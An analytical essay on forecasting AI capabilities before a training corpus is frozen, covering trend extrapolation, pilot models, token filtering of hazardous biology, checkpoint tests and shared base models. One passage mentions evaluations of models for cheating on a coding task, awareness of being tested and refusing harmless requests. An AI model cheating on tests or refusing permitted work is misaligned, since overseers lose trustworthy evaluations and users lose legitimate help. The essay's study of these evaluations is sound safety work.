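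Anthropic now describes the jump as a one-time event that raised the whole trendline. When it called Mythos 5 "on the expected trendline", it meant a line with the old slope, shifted up by the size of Mythos Preview's jump. A forecast made before April would have been too low for Mythos 5 as well.

The index could also be on trend while a particular skill isn't. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found that its result on one AI research task, a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly, was consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills. But the model was still below expert level on two tasks that need more judgement. In November METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based on observations from 23 September, 22 days after the Fable 5.1 card.

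It is unclear whether the slope is steepening again. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The recent trend must already include some of that speed-up, but if the speed-up is still growing, a straight line through past scores will underestimate future ones.

### What the planner can't see

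Mid-training and post-training happen months after the freeze and may use methods the developer has not yet invented at that point. This mattered less in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a forecast of the base model covered most of that ability. But for Beam, reinforcement learning used more chip time than pretraining, and a scaling law based on pretraining compute does not account for any of the reinforcement learning.

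Models also acquire skills that nobody planned. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos-class models could predict, better than specialised protein models, how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. The company had not explicitly trained them for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic also considered it a risk because someone could use it to design dangerous viruses.

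The tools around a model can change its score more than a new generation of model does. On an Anthropic research task that asks a model to speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 managed a 190-fold speed-up with the standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. The newer Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard tools. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of a skilled person's work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours, so Opus 4.6 falls below the first threshold with the standard tools and above the second with the experimental set. A forecast based on the 190-fold result would have underestimated what Opus 4.6 could already do.

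Mistakes in testing have the same effect. Anthropic acknowledged finding oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that put it at risk of underestimating the model. During the same round of tests, it discovered a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even if they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and concluded that its earlier decisions still stood.

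A different bug affected a test in which models try to make a small language model train faster. The test ran on whichever type of processor was available, so the scores depended partly on luck. Re-running it on a fixed processor raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 59% and left Opus 4.5's almost unchanged. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview rose from 2.6-fold to 3.7-fold, so a planner fitting a trend to the published scores would have underestimated the slope.

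Saturated tests make it hard to compare two snapshots, and they also make the starting point of a forecast less certain. In the simplest version of item response theory, the information that a test provides about a model is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.048 at 95%, so it takes about five tests at 95%, or 25 at 99%, to estimate a model's ability as precisely as one test at 50%.

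Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts. Most of the benchmarks in the index were also too easy for it, which widened the error bars on its score. By July, Anthropic had dropped another cyber benchmark, CyberGym, because it was saturated. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but METR would have needed harder tasks to rule out a larger one.

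### Allowing for the errors

The 13% in the worked example includes only the random monthly departures from the trend. A planner can add the other errors by summing their variances in the same way. The error sizes below are illustrative, except for the error in the last model's score, which roughly matches the intervals Anthropic publishes.

| Source of error at 7 months | Standard error, in points | Variance |
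|---|---|---|
| Monthly departures from the trend | 6.6 | 43.75 |
| Score of the last tested model | 2.0 | 4 |
| Slope wrong by about 0.5 a month | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Location of the threshold on the index | 5.0 | 25 |
| All together | 9.2 | 85 |

With a standard error of 9.2 points, the chance of crossing at 7 months is 21%, just above the break-even point, instead of 13%. The central forecast is still 167.5, but the threshold lies above it, so a wider distribution puts more probability above the threshold. Planners who leave out some sources of error will therefore tend to understate the risk when the forecast is below the threshold.

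These errors also skew toward underestimates, because unknown post-training methods, better tools and saturated tests all tend to make the finished model stronger than forecast. Adding two points for them brings the 7-month chance to 28%.

The 10-month forecast hardly changes. Its central estimate is exactly at the threshold, so wider errors leave the chance of crossing it at 50%, and the extra two points raise that chance to 57%. The developer should filter either way. Better forecasting is worth the effort mainly when the horizon is around seven or eight months, because a modest correction can then change the decision.

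## What pilot models and unfinished checkpoints can show earlier

A developer can replace part of the forecast with measurements. Before the freeze, it can train small pilot models on candidate data mixes and use the results to adjust the mix. During the full run, it can test checkpoints of the model itself. Checkpoint results usually come too late to change the data mix, but they can help the developer decide whether to stop the run and when to start work on safeguards.

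### Comparing data mixes with pilots

To test a filter, engineers train two small models of the same design with the same amount of compute, one on a mix that includes biology papers, for example, and one on a mix without them. They then measure how well each model predicts new text about dangerous biology and about everything else. The gap on dangerous biology shows the filter's intended effect, while the gap on other text shows how much it weakens the model elsewhere. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes shows whether the gaps grow with size.

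*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier companies comparing ordinary data mixes in much the same way. The data team uses identical settings for every pilot, and a different team then tunes the settings of the full-size run for the winning mix.

Even if every pilot uses the same settings, the choice of settings can decide which dataset does better. Wang and colleagues compared a public web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original won at one learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights), and the deduplicated version won at a slightly higher one. They suggest training pilots at a much lower learning rate than usual. When they ranked 23 data mixes this way with 125-million-parameter pilots, the order closely matched the one from fully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. The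 rank correlation was above 0.95, where 1 means the same order. But the larger models were only eight times the size of the pilots, while Beam's final model was nearly 80 times the size of its smallest pilots.

Some pilot results reverse at larger model sizes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of that sample. With a 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filtered versions looked likely to stay ahead of the unfiltered sample however long training lasted. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five after enough training.

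These were filters for quality, and the models trained on a small sample many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive could start to beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 operations. That is 2,000 times the illustrative run of 5 × 10^26, so developers have no reason to drop their quality filters yet. Still, a team that piloted only at 15 million parameters would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger models.

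A developer can also run a pilot at full size and stop it early. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how a newly formed team trained an open 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. The team first ran two pilots, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, about a third of the main run's total when combined. It used them to find faults and chose not to extrapolate their scores. The pilot models produced advertisements, which the team traced to low-quality web pages left in the corpus. A model also answered a request for dinner ideas with a quiz question from a poorly filtered dataset.

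At 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team changed the data and the training settings together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the data. A safety team could also use a full-size pilot to check a data filter, by prompting the model for material that the filter should have removed.

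### Token-level filtering

The best public evidence on how a safety filter's effect changes with model size comes from Rathi and Radford, who filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a page about farming contains two sentences about a virus, a document filter must keep or remove the whole page, while a token filter can remove only those sentences.

The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to make a model bad at medicine without making it worse at related subjects such as biology. To label the training data, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and also marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained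 a small classifier on these labels and ran it over a corpus of educational web pages.

Rathi and Radford tested two versions of a token filter. In one, the model could still read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaced them. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each version, on the unfiltered corpus, and on a corpus with whole medical documents taken out.

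The study measured the filters' effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute, the slowdown is 10. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine, though token filtering made them slightly worse at biology.

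Exam results exist only for the 1.8-billion-parameter models, because the smaller ones did too badly, even without a filter, to show whether filtering made a difference. Similarly, Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out viral proteins made their protein models significantly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A team whose pilots stopped at 150 million would have concluded that the filter didn't affect this skill.

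Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning how language works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its progress on virology comes from virology papers. If this is right, a small pilot will understate the filter's effect on the full model.

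### From a pilot to the full model

The trend can be extrapolated if the loss on the filtered subject follows a power law. Write A × C^(−α) for the unfiltered model's loss at compute C and B × C^(−β) for the filtered model's, with β smaller than α because the filtered model improves more slowly. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = k × C^(1 − β/α)

where k is a constant. The slowdown therefore grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

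Suppose two pilots, one with ten times the compute of the other, show slowdowns of 10 and 30. The slowdown then grows by a factor of 3 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the full run uses 1,000 times the compute of the larger pilot, its slowdown should be 30 × 3³, or 810. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the factor, since 2.5 would give about 470 and 3.5 about 1,290.

Even an accurate slowdown only compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one. In a full run of 5 × 10^26 operations, a slowdown of 810 would leave the model about as good on the filtered subject as an unfiltered one trained with 6 × 10^23, roughly a fifth of Beam's compute. A slowdown of 30 would put it level with a model that used about five times Beam's compute, which could still know a lot of biology. To find out whether that is dangerous, the developer has to look at test results for older models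 trained with similar compute. The comparison also covers only how well the model predicts text, not what post-training adds.

The trend may also fail to hold for very large models. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which these models become good enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Small pilot models are poorly suited to answering it because they need many examples to learn anything, but they can show how much a bad classifier weakens the filter. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering significantly less effective.

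So a pilot gives the developer better estimates for the filter but little information about p, the chance that the unfiltered model will cross the threshold. That can still change the decision. In the earlier example, a filter with a 50% chance of working was worth using only if p was above 40%. If pilots raise the estimated chance of the filter working to 80%, the break-even value of p falls to 18 / (0.8 × 90), or 25%. A developer who forecasts p at 28% would then switch from keeping the biology papers to filtering them out.

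### Why a raw checkpoint scores too low

After the freeze, the developer can measure checkpoints of the model itself. These have the full-size design and are trained on the real data, which removes most of the guesswork about scale. But a raw checkpoint, like a base model, usually scores lower than the finished model will.

Part of the shortfall comes from the output format. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested base models on fixing bugs in real software projects, showing each model the first three steps of another model's attempt and letting it continue. On a sample of 100 tasks, one base model solved 4% when it had to write its actions in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% with the same weights when it could use a looser mixture of text and tags.

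Rathi and Radford saw a similar jump after briefly training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on new questions from the same sources rose from 23%, roughly what guessing would give, to 66%.

The rest of the shortfall is ability that the model doesn't have yet. On the full set of 500 software tasks, one of Qin and colleagues' base models solved 34% in a single attempt, and its post-trained version solved 49%. For another, the figures were 38% and 74%. The base and post-trained models ran under different conditions, so the gaps are only a rough guide to what post-training adds. They also differ widely, at 15 and 36 points, so it is hard to correct a base model's score by adding a standard allowance.

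A checkpoint also does worse than a finished model trained on the same amount of text. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with separate models that had completed runs of 20 billion and 40 billion, and the checkpoints were consistently worse. This is probably because developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lets the model settle, and a mid-run checkpoint hasn't been through that phase. A scaling law fitted to completed pilots will therefore predict a higher score than a mid-run checkpoint gets, even if the run is going to plan.

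### Fine-tuning a copy

Fine-tuning an unfinished checkpoint gives a better measure of its capabilities. The developer copies the checkpoint, briefly trains the copy on questions with good answers, and tests it while the main run continues. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the copy should also be trained to comply with every request, like the helpful-only versions that developers test later.

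The compute needed is small. *No Second Run* used 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following, or 0.05% of the pretraining tokens. In a 90-day run, one pass over a set of the same relative size would take about an hour on the whole cluster, or about five days on 1% of it.

That team found that raw scores can hide progress. Between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens, the raw checkpoints stayed near 61 on the team's benchmarks, but fine-tuned versions of them rose from 65.3 to 66.8 on a different set. Between 8.1 trillion and 11.5 trillion tokens, the raw scores again stayed roughly flat while the fine-tuned ones rose from 70.5 to 72.9. These gains are modest, and the team didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so the small steps between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise.

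The raw and fine-tuned scores also ranked the checkpoints differently, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the earlier part of the run and 0.44 in the later part. The raw score was less informative about the fine-tuned ranking late in the run, when the checkpoints were closest to the finished model.

Fine-tuning an unfinished checkpoint can't reveal abilities that the model will learn only from later data. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining scored 36% on a set of mathematics problems after a short fine-tuning, and one from the end of mid-training scored 74% after nearly the same fine-tuning. The last checkpoint got three passes over the fine-tuning data and the others got two, which may explain a little of the rise. Most of the rise probably came from mid-training, so no test at the end of general pretraining could have measured it.

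### Following the trend across checkpoints

A single checkpoint evaluation measures only the model's current capabilities, but a developer who evaluates several checkpoints in the same way can extrapolate the trend to the end of the training run.

The invented index in the earlier forecast has a threshold of 175 and was forecast to reach 167.5 over a seven-month horizon. If the developer fine-tunes and tests checkpoints from days 7.5, 15 and 30 of a 90-day run, and they score 136, 142 and 148, each doubling of training has added 6 points. Day 90 is 1.58 doublings after day 30, so the fine-tuned model should reach about 157.5 by then. If the previous model gained another 20 points between this kind of test and its final assessment, the new estimate is 177.5.

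The developer shouldn't throw away the old forecast. It can average the two estimates and give each a weight of one over its variance. Without the uncertainty about where the threshold lies, the old forecast had a variance of 60. If the checkpoint estimate has a standard error of 5 points, its variance is 25, and

combined estimate = (167.5/60 + 177.5/25) / (1/60 + 1/25) = 174.6

The combined variance is 17.6. Adding back the threshold's variance of 25 gives a standard error of 6.5 points, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 21% to 47%.

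The slope is reliable only while the data mix stays the same. *No Second Run* reports changing the mix at about 7 trillion and 8 trillion tokens. The raw score had been flat for 2.9 trillion tokens before the first change, then rose by 3.3 points in the next half-trillion. The paper also reports changing how the model represents word positions, so the new mix may not explain the whole gain.

Qin and colleagues saw a bigger jump in a model they trained themselves. It solved 10% of the software tasks at the end of its second training stage and 27% at the end of the third, which was the first to include examples of agents at work and to use longer texts. Extrapolating from the first two stages would not have predicted this jump. A set of ordinary benchmarks also failed to capture some of the progress, rising by 0.09 points in the last third of the third stage while the software score rose by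 4.35. Checkpoint tests should therefore resemble the capability the developer is worried about.

Since these errors mostly make a checkpoint look weaker than the finished model will be, a low score is less informative than a high one. Developers can allow for this by setting an alarm below the capability threshold. Google DeepMind does this for its finished models, using "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a capability threshold before the next assessment. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish, and the company concluded that it had not reached the capability threshold.

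### Early signs in Mythos Preview and Gemini

In one case, early evidence changed what a frontier developer did. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, and it attributes the review to "early indications in the training" that the model would probably have very strong general capabilities.

The statement does not specify what the indications were, when they appeared or whether they came from pretraining or post-training. They concerned general ability and affected internal access. Anthropic attributes its decision to limit the release to cyber capabilities that it found later, in testing. The company reports no change to the training data in response.

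In an experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, fine-tuned copies of two pretrained Gemini models behaved very similarly to the production models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pretraining and gave them supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's own mixture of examples. The production models had also gone through the other training stages, such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmless requests, answers to harmful ones, cheating on a coding task, and responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

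If that held generally, a developer could preview most of a model's behaviour right after pretraining, before reinforcement learning. But the team presents the result as informal, doesn't extend it to other companies' models, and notes it may change in future versions of Gemini. A commenter suggested that Google's later safety training might simply be weak, in which case the same experiment at another company could find larger differences. Another asked how the models behaved before fine-tuning. The post doesn't report this, so readers can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining.

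The bigger limitation for a capability threshold is that the experiment measured how the models behave and didn't test whether they could help with a virus or write an exploit. Beam kept gaining ability throughout reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned base model probably predicts a finished model's behavior much better than its capabilities. The experiment also used completed base models, and a mid-pretraining checkpoint would be a less reliable guide.

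### What an early reading can still change

If a developer gets a credible capability result on day 30 of a 90-day pretraining run, 60 days of training remain, compared with 10 if the result comes on day 80. Results arrive some days after the developer saves the checkpoint, and at this stage they would rely on automated tests, since red-teaming and uplift trials take weeks.

If tests of an unfinished checkpoint give worrying results, the developer can stop and restart with a filtered corpus, change the data that the model hasn't been trained on yet, or continue and prepare stronger safeguards.

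Stopping on day d wastes d days of training, and the filter costs the same 18 days of usefulness as in the earlier example. Continuing risks a restart after the final assessment, which would cost 108 days: 90 for pretraining and two and a half weeks for preparation and repeated later work. If q is the chance that the finished model will cross the threshold, stopping is better when

q > (d + 18) / 108

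| Day of the reading | Training unspent | Chance of crossing that justifies a restart | Days until the final assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 days | 44% | 148 |
| 60 | 30 days | 72% | 118 |
| 80 | 10 days | 91% | 98 |

The last column uses the middle estimates of the step lengths, with nine weeks for later training and six for testing, minus two and a half weeks for overlap.

The 47% from the worked trend would barely justify stopping on day 30. By day 80 the developer would need to be almost certain, because most of the run would be complete. The formula assumes that the filtered corpus is ready to load. If preparing it takes another 14 days, the break-even point on day 30 rises to 57%, and the developer should continue. A team that has built the filter for its pilots can avoid this delay by preparing both versions of the corpus before the run starts.

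The mid-run changes in *No Second Run* show that changing the remaining data is practical, but it does little to remove a subject the model has been learning from the start. If the biology papers are spread evenly through the corpus, the model has already seen a third of them by day 30. If ability on the subject depended only on how many of the papers the model had read, filtering the rest would give a slowdown of about 3, compared with 30 or 7,000 for Rathi and Radford's filters. On day 80, the same estimate gives 1.1.

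Even those figures are probably too optimistic. By the same simple reasoning, filtering with half the labels missing should have cut Roland and colleagues' model to 50% of its effective compute on the sensitive subjects, but the model kept 85%.

This option is much more useful if the developer puts the sensitive material last. If the biology papers don't enter training until day 70, the developer can drop them at any time before then. A checkpoint from day 60 wouldn't show what the papers would add, but the developer could fine-tune a copy on them and test it. Roland and colleagues' fine-tuned branches suggest that this would be a fair test, although their models had only 800 million parameters. The developer would in effect postpone the freeze for this part of the corpus by more than two months, and would decide whether to include it based on a measurement instead of a forecast.

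An early warning stays useful longest if the developer intends to continue training and strengthen safeguards. If better classifiers and access controls take 30 days to build, staff who get a reading on day 80 can still finish them before the final assessment 98 days later. At a 47% chance that the model will cross the threshold, starting early saves an average of 14 days compared with waiting for the assessment, whether the reading comes on day 30 or day 80.

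Protection against theft is more urgent, because a thief could take a checkpoint long before the final assessment and finish training it elsewhere. Internal use can also start weeks before the assessment, as it did with Mythos Preview. A developer that gets a worrying test result on day 30 can secure the weights while the model is still weak. By day 80, a nearly complete model may have spent weeks on systems designed for a less dangerous one.

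## How overlapping model generations change the gap

The forecasts above assumed fixed horizons of seven and ten months. In practice, the horizon depends on how often a developer freezes a new corpus, because developers start on the next model before they have the last one's results. Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro when it announced that Gemini 4's pretraining had begun.

Anthropic's generations seem to overlap too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) refers to the company's models by number, and its "Model 3 Early" is the snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR evaluated in September. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026) uses a chart from that assessment that dates each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The chart puts "Model 4" in late September, about six weeks before METR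 published its findings on Mythos 5.2. If Model 4 is the next generation, as its number suggests, its corpus froze long before anyone had finished assessing Model 3. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a developer freezes a corpus every T months and the gap, L, is the same each time. On the day of a freeze, the corpus from k rounds earlier is kT months old. The developer has finished assessing the model trained on it only if kT is at least L. The newest tested model is therefore

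k = ⌈L / T⌉

generations back, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each model's final assessment comes L months after its own freeze, so two assessments are as far apart as the two freezes. The forecast horizon is then

h = T × ⌈L / T⌉

With a gap of seven months, the formula gives these results:

| Months between freezes (T) | Newest tested model | Forecast horizon (h) | Later corpora already frozen when a result arrives | Months from a bad freeze to the first corrected model's assessment |
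|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 generation back | 12 months | 0 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 generations back | 9 months | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 7 generations back | 7 months | 6 | 14 |

If a developer freezes a corpus every three months (T = 3) and a model reaches its final assessment seven months after its freeze (L = 7), L/T is 2.33, which rounds up to three generations, or nine months. More frequent freezes give the developer fresher evidence, but the horizon can't fall below L because the new model itself takes that long to reach its final assessment.

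These differences are large enough to change a decision. In the invented forecast with a threshold at 175, the chance of crossing it is 13% at seven months, 37% at nine and 72% at twelve. With a break-even point of 20%, the developer would keep the biology papers at seven months but filter them out at nine or twelve.

The last two columns concern a mistake in the data mix. A developer that freezes every three months learns about the mistake at month 7, after it has frozen two more corpora at months 3 and 6, probably with the same mistake. It can first correct the mix at month 9 and assess the corrected model at month 16. Monthly freezes would bring the correction forward by two months but leave six flawed corpora in the pipeline.

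Freezing a new corpus every month is unrealistic on a single cluster. If pretraining takes 72 days on the whole cluster, a developer that starts a run every month can give each one only about 42% of the compute that a 72-day run uses. It would have to train smaller models or accept a longer gap.

Because of the rounding, a short delay can lengthen the horizon by a full T. With T = 3, a gap of exactly six months gives a horizon of six months, but a gap of six months and 11 days gives a horizon of nine. In the second case, the previous model's final assessment just misses the freeze, so the developer has to rely on the model before it. Waiting helps most here, because delaying the freeze by 11 days adds evidence from one more generation.

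Real schedules are irregular, and a more general version of the formula covers them:

h = L + a

where a is the time since the newest final assessment. Every day of postponement adds a day to a, until another assessment arrives and resets it to zero. A delay therefore shortens the horizon only if a new result comes in before it ends.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. If Anthropic had already frozen the corpus, the delay lengthens the gap by at least six weeks. If it can still change the data mix, the gap stays the same, but the assessment of Mythos 5.2 will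 be about two months old by January. The delay would give Anthropic better evidence for choosing its data only if it finishes assessing another model, perhaps Model 4, before the new freeze.

Nobody outside the companies knows T, the time between new main corpora. Anthropic has stated five different training data cutoffs for its models between July 2025 and June 2026, an average of 2.75 months apart. Some of those dates probably reflect late additions to an older corpus, so three months is likely near the low end of the range for T.

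### Reusing a tested base

A developer can shorten the effective gap by building several models on one base model. When it starts on the second, it has already tested one trained on the same main corpus, and only the later training is new. By the middle estimate for each step, later training and testing take 12.5 weeks, about half of the full 25.3 weeks.

In the invented forecast with all the sources of error included, the chance of crossing falls from 21% at seven months to under 1% at three. But that calculation assumes that progress on a fixed base follows the general trend. Beam kept improving throughout reinforcement learning, so a developer that greatly increases compute for this stage could exceed the trend without changing the main corpus.

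Mid-training is similarly a second, smaller freeze. Material the developer adds at this stage reaches final assessment within about three months, and the developer can choose it using newer results than it had for the main corpus. Mid-training can't reliably remove what the base model has learned, so this only helps with additions.

Developers can also shorten testing by relying partly on results from an earlier model. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it built on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It had evaluated 3.7 Flash in full and found that the model reached none of the capability levels in its safety framework. DeepMind then found no meaningful new capabilities in 3.8 Flash in the areas the framework covers, so it concluded that the newer model was unlikely to reach those levels either.

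Anthropic's argument for Opus 5 is stronger because the model it used for comparison was more capable. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5, whose card it had published 45 days earlier, and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. An evaluator who knows that a new model is weaker than a tested one has an upper limit on its risk, but similarity to a slightly older model doesn't provide one, and small differences can add up. If each release gains 2 points on the invented index and the comparison can't detect a gain below 3, four releases can add 8 points without triggering a full test. Comparing each new model with the last fully tested one avoids this.

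### Claude models with the same cutoff

Outsiders mostly look for shared bases by comparing stated cutoffs. Anthropic's models fall into groups:

| Stated training data cutoff | Models |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| January 2026 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 |
| May 2026 | Opus 5 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |

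The first three rows come from two versions of Anthropic's support page on training data, and the last from Anthropic's *Models overview*.

A shared base is the most natural explanation for some of these groups. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were released only 42 days apart, on 16 April and 28 May 2026, according to the release list *Anthropic's large language models*. Anthropic would have had little reason to pretrain two similar models from scratch so close together, and if it had, it would probably have included some text from after January in the second. The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

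The models with a January cutoff probably don't all share a base. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both have that cutoff, but they are very different models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the model as "Mythos-class" and more capable than any it had made generally available. Opus 4.8 answers instead when a question triggers Fable 5's safeguards.

The June group is even harder to explain with a single base model. Its four models range in price from $10 to $0.10 per million input tokens. Price depends on more than size, but a company could hardly sell the same large network at a hundredth of the price.

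Different bases can end up with the same cutoff in at least two ways. The developer can pretrain models of several sizes on one corpus, or give several older bases the same recent data in mid-training. Mid-training on recent data could also explain how Opus 5, with its May cutoff, might still share a base with Opus 4.8.

The EU summary for Opus 5 is weak evidence that the model doesn't build on an earlier one. Under "Model dependencies", Anthropic wrote "Not applicable", whereas Google names the earlier model that each recent Flash model builds on. However, Anthropic may not count an unreleased base model as a dependency. Its card for Fable 5.1 is also inconclusive, since Anthropic calls the model "a new large language model" without explaining how much of it is new.

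Reuse also distorts the interval from cutoff to release. Counted from the last day of the stated cutoff month, the interval was 170 days for Sonnet 4.6, 75 for Opus 4.7, 117 for Opus 4.8 and 129 for Fable 5. It drops when Anthropic moves to newer data and then grows with each release that shares the cutoff. The 42-day increase from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is the time between their releases, so it doesn't measure how quickly Anthropic trains or tests a model.

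For someone choosing a data mix, a shared corpus matters nearly as much as a shared base. If Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 were trained on the same corpus, Opus 4.7 was effectively a very large pilot for Fable 5. But its results came only 54 days before Fable 5's card. Because the gap is at least 84 days, that was too late to change Fable 5's corpus. The results could still have helped Anthropic predict Fable 5's capabilities and prepare safeguards.

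### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's releases between December 2025 and April 2026 show how a developer can stagger work on different bases, though most of that account is inference. The company's stated cutoffs and launch prices are public:

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 30 September 2024 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 |
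| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 31 August 2025 | $2.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1 December 2025 | $5.00 |

Some outside observers infer from the table that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 share one base, and that GPT-5.5 has a new and larger one. The inference about GPT-5.5 has better support. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports a fully retrained base, and the price doubled. The inference about the three earlier models rests on their matching cutoffs, and the Claude models illustrate the weakness of that evidence.

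Public evidence doesn't settle whether GPT-5.2 had a new base. Its cutoff is 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, it costs more, and it showed a different pattern when observers tested how well the models remembered events from different months. These differences suggest a new base. But if The Next Web is right that GPT-5.5 was the first full retraining since GPT-4.5, then GPT-5.2 must have used an older base with newer data added. GPT-5.2's poor recall of events between mid-2024 and mid-2025 fits that explanation, although it could also come from a faulty mid-training stage on a new base.

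The observers also suggest that OpenAI first releases a new base model with just enough reinforcement learning to beat the previous model, then releases several stronger versions with more reinforcement learning while it pretrains the next base. Each release would then improve modestly on the last, even though the bases differ a lot. This is consistent with press reports in December 2025 that OpenAI had fixed problems in pretraining and moved on to a bigger model, but the link between the codenames in those reports and the released models is a guess.

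If the theory is right, the first assessment of a model on a new base will be a poor guide to what that base can eventually do. An evaluator who found GPT-5.5 below some threshold in April should have expected stronger models on the same base within months and set an alarm level accordingly.

Release dates also make the forecast horizon look shorter than it was. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) puts GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4, but OpenAI must have frozen GPT-5.5's main corpus long before it released GPT-5.4. Counting back the middle estimate of 177 days from 23 April gives an estimated freeze around 28 October 2025. The newest model OpenAI had finished testing by then was probably GPT-5, from August, so the horizon was about eight and a half months. If the freeze came as late as the stated cutoff of 1 December, OpenAI already had GPT-5.1's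 results, and the horizon was a little over five months. Under either assumption, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after the freeze.

### Old bases and larger ones

When a developer keeps building on an old base model, its data choices can affect new models long after it made them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, still has the Gemini 3 family's January 2025 cutoff in some subjects. Many observers believe that OpenAI used a single base for its flagship models from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. If so, corpus decisions that OpenAI made before the spring of 2024 still affected new releases a year and a half later.

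A long-lived base model has a safety advantage because the developer has had time to test it thoroughly. But users don't benefit from a better data filter until the developer replaces the base. If the developer freezes a corpus at month 0, learns at month 7 that it contains too much dangerous biology, and keeps building on that base until month 18, every model in between starts with that knowledge. Better post-training might also draw out abilities that earlier tests missed. A model could then cross a capability threshold in 2026 partly because of documents the developer chose in 2024, before it had the filters or tests that would have flagged them.

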